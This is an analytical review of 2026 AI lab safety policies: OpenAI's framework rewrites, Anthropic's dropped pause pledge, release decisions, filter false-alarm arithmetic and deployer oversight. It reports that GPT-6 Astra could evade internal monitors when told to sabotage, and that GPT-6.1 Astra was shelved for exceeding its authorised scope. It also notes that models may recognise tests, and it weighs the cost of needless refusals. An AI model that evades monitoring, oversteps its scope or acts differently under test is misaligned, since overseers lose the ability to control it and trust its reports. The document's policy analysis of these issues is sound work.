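No level of ability rules out release under these rules, so a lot depends on the word "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but finds the required level of assurance very unclear. The reviewer isn't very worried about this, because OpenAI would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happened and could then withdraw the model. That seems right for fraud, but it's less reassuring for biological weapons because the first successful misuse could be catastrophic.

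The framework also became more permissive in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model with more than a "medium" risk. After the update, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

OpenAI has been changing the framework again since the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, calls for a broader approach than the current version, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a rewrite was under way. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence,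 that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Some of the most demanding protections, such as a security standard meant to stop very capable attackers from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI also notes that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had.

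Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. The company argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, that society faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

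The argument depends on how rivals respond when one developer pauses. Suppose three developers each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe in a given year, for a total of about 3%. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 2%. But if its customers and staff move to the other two, and this raises the risk from each to 1.5%, the total returns to about 3%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up a firm promise because of a forecast.

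Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
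| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two rows leave out what may be the most likely case, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases that the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't commit to one.

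Critics objected more to the change of terms than to the reasoning. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from unconditional to conditional commitments "massive" and recalled that Anthropic's staff had never described the old policy as depending on competitors. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety commitments. This last effect is probably the most serious, because rivals have little reason to hold back in return for a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome.

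### When is the threshold for AI research met?

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, partly because it struggled to define that research threshold. A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates "dramatically", meaning two years' worth of progress in one, for reasons that probably include automation. For example, if computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold, and two years' worth of progress would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

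The July version also excludes cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by the same amount. Anthropic reasons that such a trend could continue without accelerating. The exclusion makes the threshold easier to measure, but a company could rely on AI for half of its progress without meeting it.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this claim on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on existing models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, but they make it harder to say whether Anthropic already has a "highly capable" model and the duties that come with one.

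Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks. If a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give the full version to an independent reviewer, who publishes comments. The August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

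### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It claimed that such models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The risk was that attackers would use Astra to exploit those flaws first. As a compromise, OpenAI released the model broadly but limited its strongest cyber functions to vetted users.

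OpenAI also extended its monitoring for unauthorised actions to every customer session in which Astra uses tools. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing power this requires as significant. For its internal training and testing, the company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. The threshold therefore had consequences, although it didn't stop the release.

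The same overview concedes that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI judged this acceptable because Astra broke rules less often overall, and because most of the evidence came from tests in which it had told Astra to evade detection. A few months later, OpenAI proposed common industry thresholds. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the first condition for passing one would be proof that developers can monitor the model well enough.

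One criticism is that OpenAI takes too many risks. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of its safety reports at launch, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that the company's culture is broken, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of TechCrunch's account. His complaint is about the company as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether this release was a mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting the best models gains only a few months, which supports releasing them.

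### Restricting Claude Mythos

Anthropic released the September version of its Mythos model in two forms and restricted access to the one with fewer safeguards. It fears that well-resourced attackers could gain significantly from the model. In a 2024 description of its plans for tiered access, Anthropic (2026) says it would judge organisations that want weaker safeguards by whether they are trustworthy and whether their use is beneficial.

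Anthropic's experience with its own systems gives some idea of the benefit to defenders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in November that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in them, which he considered typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. It is unclear from this figure how many of the issues an attacker could have exploited. Vetting also favours organisations with security staff to apply and act on the results. A small hospital with old software may need the help more but is probably less likely to get it.

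thezvi reports that Amodei lists the delay of Mythos and very aggressive filtering of biology among choices that cost Anthropic a lot. thezvi accepts that they were costly but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced the company's hand in several cases on Amodei's list. Anthropic doesn't claim that the restrictions are secure. Before it sold shares to the public in November, it warned investors that it might fail to identify which abilities need restricting and that people might get round the limits, as NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports.

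### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and delaying the next Claude

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back to meet its safety standards, and accepts slower releases as a consequence.

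The delay to customers seems to have been short, since the system card for GPT-6.2 is dated 17 November. It's unclear how much the delay improved safety, because the GPT-6.2 models did worse than GPT-6 Astra in some safety tests. The new precautions were expensive for OpenAI, whose tighter security for training and testing had already "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" by August.

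Anthropic delayed its next model too. Mathur reports that the company moved the start of its first training stage from November to January to improve security and alignment, and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

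These decisions would have been hard to predict from the companies' written policies. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model. OpenAI released a model that reached its highest threshold for cybersecurity, then shelved a successor because it tended to exceed its instructions, a problem of behaviour rather than ability. Recent incidents and the judgement of a few executives seem to have mattered at least as much as the thresholds.

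Those executives' incentives therefore matter. NPR reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale and that each of its seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion. A trust meant to protect the company's mission can appoint four of the seven directors, but the co-founders could dissolve it if they all agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for more tests.

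OpenAI wants shared thresholds partly so that cautious companies don't lose business to reckless ones. Anthropic cited the same problem when it dropped its pledge. Amodei proposes a law that would let regulators block both releases and internal use. A common rule would remove the excuse that a rival would go ahead anyway, at least among the companies it covers.

### The price of a false alarm

Much of the burden of caution falls on people who ask for legitimate help. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the rest will block 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 500 blocked requests is harmful.

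The filter refuses about 505 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, so it's worth using if one harmful answer does at least 505 times as much damage as one needless refusal. A usable plan for a mass attack easily meets that threshold, but one more phishing email probably doesn't when fraudsters can get the same text from other models.

Developers can improve the tradeoff by adding a slower, more careful check of the requests the filter flags. If the second check keeps 95% of the flagged harmful requests blocked and clears 98% of the flagged harmless ones, 94 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones stay blocked. OpenAI monitors its own agents in similar stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. The second stage helps much less if both stages make the same mistakes.

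Safe completion makes false alarms less harmful because the user still gets a general answer. Verified access is meant for defenders who need exact details, though an approved user can still turn hostile or lose control of their account.

Applying a stricter filter only to suspicious accounts can limit the number of false alarms. Suppose flagged accounts send only 10,000 of the 10 million requests but half of the 100 harmful ones. Then 1 in 200 requests from flagged accounts is harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 overall. A stricter filter that wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests would refuse about 500 if OpenAI applied it only to these accounts, and 500,000 if it applied it to everyone. Innocent people whose accounts are flagged would still have more harmless requests refused, and they may not know why the model has become less helpful to them.

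### Information that is available elsewhere

Developers often defend an answer by pointing out that the user could have found the same information with a search engine. Anthropic made this point when it objected that GAO had not compared the chatbots with ordinary searches. In 2025, OpenAI used similar reasoning when it was willing to match a rival's critical-risk release, but the comparison was with a competitor's model instead of a search engine.

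Anthropic's policy puts some limits on the argument that a model can be released because it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if the added risk is small. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. These rules address a weakness in the argument, because three companies with similar models can each say truthfully that withdrawing its own would change little.

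On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, even when the details are available online. Bot Mutiny reports that the limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. They cover reconstructions of attacks, including the weapons and equipment used and how the attackers obtained them.

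The October limits changed OpenAI's approach. In April, the company had said that people bring up violence for historical, political and personal reasons, and that it trained ChatGPT to distinguish these conversations from dangerous ones. Under the October limits, ChatGPT gives a historian and an aspiring attacker the same reduced answer to some questions.

When a fact is already public, a model adds little to someone's ability to find it, but marginal risk also depends on how many people attempt an attack. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* quotes OpenAI's concern about detailed comparisons of the scale of harm "that could amplify an attacker's notoriety". If some attackers want to outdo earlier ones, a ranking could encourage them even if every number in it came from a newspaper. A model can also make public facts more useful by gathering them in one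 place.

Both reasons are plausible, but OpenAI has published nothing to show how often either applies. Under the policy, a journalist checking how a killer got his gun, or a researcher comparing attacks before and after a change in the law, now gets less help. Chip.pl's *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's less official motive is to protect itself against claims that its chatbot told someone something it shouldn't have. Fear of lawsuits and concern for safety often lead to the same restrictions, so we can't tell from the policy alone which mattered more. However, a company worried mainly about lawsuits would have little reason to count the researchers it turned away.

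Other measures OpenAI announced also raise the problem of false alarms. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems to fixate on violence, and OpenAI may suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. According to Bot Mutiny, the company didn't define the warning signs or say how many adults its age prediction mistakes for teenagers. Those adults can prove their age through an outside company. Chip.pl cites a Common Sense Media report on missed cases, which found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late, or not at all, after worrying conversations about self-harm, depression or eating disorders.

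OpenAI could test whether the limits work by giving independent researchers a sample of conversations from before and after the change. The researchers could count how many restricted answers would have gone to people with a plausible legitimate purpose, and how many to people who showed signs of planning violence. They still couldn't see what users found elsewhere after a refusal.

### Hospitals, law firms and software teams

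The thresholds concern catastrophes. For everyday residual harm, such as a wrong drug dose or an invented legal precedent, developers leave many of the decisions to the organisations that use their models. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that in high-stakes settings these organisations could have people review the output, ground it in additional context, or avoid such uses.

Anthropic and OpenAI now require human review in some high-stakes uses. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that the Anthropic usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 requires organisations using Claude in high-risk health, legal and financial work to have a person with the authority to review and change its recommendations. Particle.news' *OpenAI Clarifies ChatGPT Rules* reports that OpenAI bans automated high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as healthcare, finance, education and migration.

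A hospital can satisfy these rules and still get poor results, because clinicians can have authority without the time or knowledge to use it well. Clinicians in the African review often acted on harmful recommendations, and those in the Kenyan trial often ignored sound alerts. A hospital should therefore measure how often its staff accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. If it measured only the first, it could improve its record by teaching staff to ignore the model.

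Grounding may help a hospital more than most users. A model that can read the patient's record may detect the kidney disease that makes ibuprofen dangerous. Tools that searched the medical literature also had the lowest rates of severe error in the NOHARM tests. Avoiding models still looks sensible for some uses, such as deciding without a nurse which emergency patients can wait. ChatGPT Health's poor results on emergencies came from one early test, but the harm from a missed emergency can be irreversible.

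In a law firm, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it. The American Bar Association advised in *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) that the amount of checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. Checking can use up most of the time a model saves. Suppose a model saves four hours on a filing with 20 citations. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to read the relevant part of each case, checking takes three hours and 20 minutes, and the firm saves only 40 minutes. Confirming only that each case exists might take 20 minutes in total, but it wouldn't catch a real case that the model had misdescribed. The firm saves the most time by checking the least, which may be why courts keep finding these errors.

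A firm can make checking easier by having the model work only from judgments in a legal database and quote the passage it relies on. The lawyer then has to read a paragraph in context instead of searching for it. The model may still miss a relevant case, so this approach suits questions about known documents better than open-ended research.

Software teams are in a better position, because they can test code before release and undo many mistakes afterwards. Some projects still avoid the risk. In 2024 Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system built largely by volunteers, banned contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. A team that wants the benefits could accept model-written code that produces an internal report after ordinary review, but require a security specialist to examine anything that handles passwords or payments. It could also reserve a few critical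 components for human programmers.

The evidence of benefit is strongest for this group, though the size of the benefit depends on what researchers count. He and colleagues reported in July 2026 that AI was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes) and a flat rate of reverts (changes a team later undoes). This is encouraging, because a large increase in bad code should have raised the revert rate. But even at a flat rate, a team that used to make 100 changes and revert two will now make 209 and revert about four. Hidden security flaws also may not show up as reverts.

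Demirer and colleagues reported in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. Review is one likely bottleneck, because somebody has to find the patches that pass the automatic tests but aren't fit to merge. In METR's study, about half of the patches that passed were unfit. Reviewers could raise the number of releases by letting more patches through, but some of that gain would harm users.

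### Legal duties and harm to outsiders

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop models or systems, and deployers, which use them. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses a systemic risk, the provider must also test it with adversarial methods, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

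An organisation that deploys a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs. These duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A system for triaging emergency patients is on the high-risk list, but a programmer's coding assistant or a law firm's research tool generally isn't. Professional rules and ordinary liability still apply to all three.

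Developers now write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published one in May to explain how its practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI says its framework goes beyond current legal requirements in some respects. Anthropic also separates its legal compliance from its scaling policy. According to thezvi, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than the policy and contains nothing binding on models the company uses only internally. If he's right, enforcing the document would not address risks such as the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

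Most of these arrangements assume that the people who accept a risk also benefit. A programmer who uses an agent gets faster work in return for occasional bugs. But the agent's mistake may also let someone steal the password of a person who never agreed to that exchange. Others who never agreed to the risk include a litigant whose opponent cites invented cases, the other person in a quarrel that a sycophantic chatbot has judged after hearing only one side, and the victim of a fraudster who used a model to write better messages.

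A company has less reason to prevent harm that it doesn't pay for. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn its developer $50 million and cause $80 million of damage to people who aren't its customers. If courts make the developer pay for a tenth of that damage, it still gains $42 million by releasing early. If it had to pay for all of the damage, it would lose $30 million. In practice, courts often can't assign the cost this precisely, since a fraud victim may never learn which model wrote the message, or whether a model was involved.
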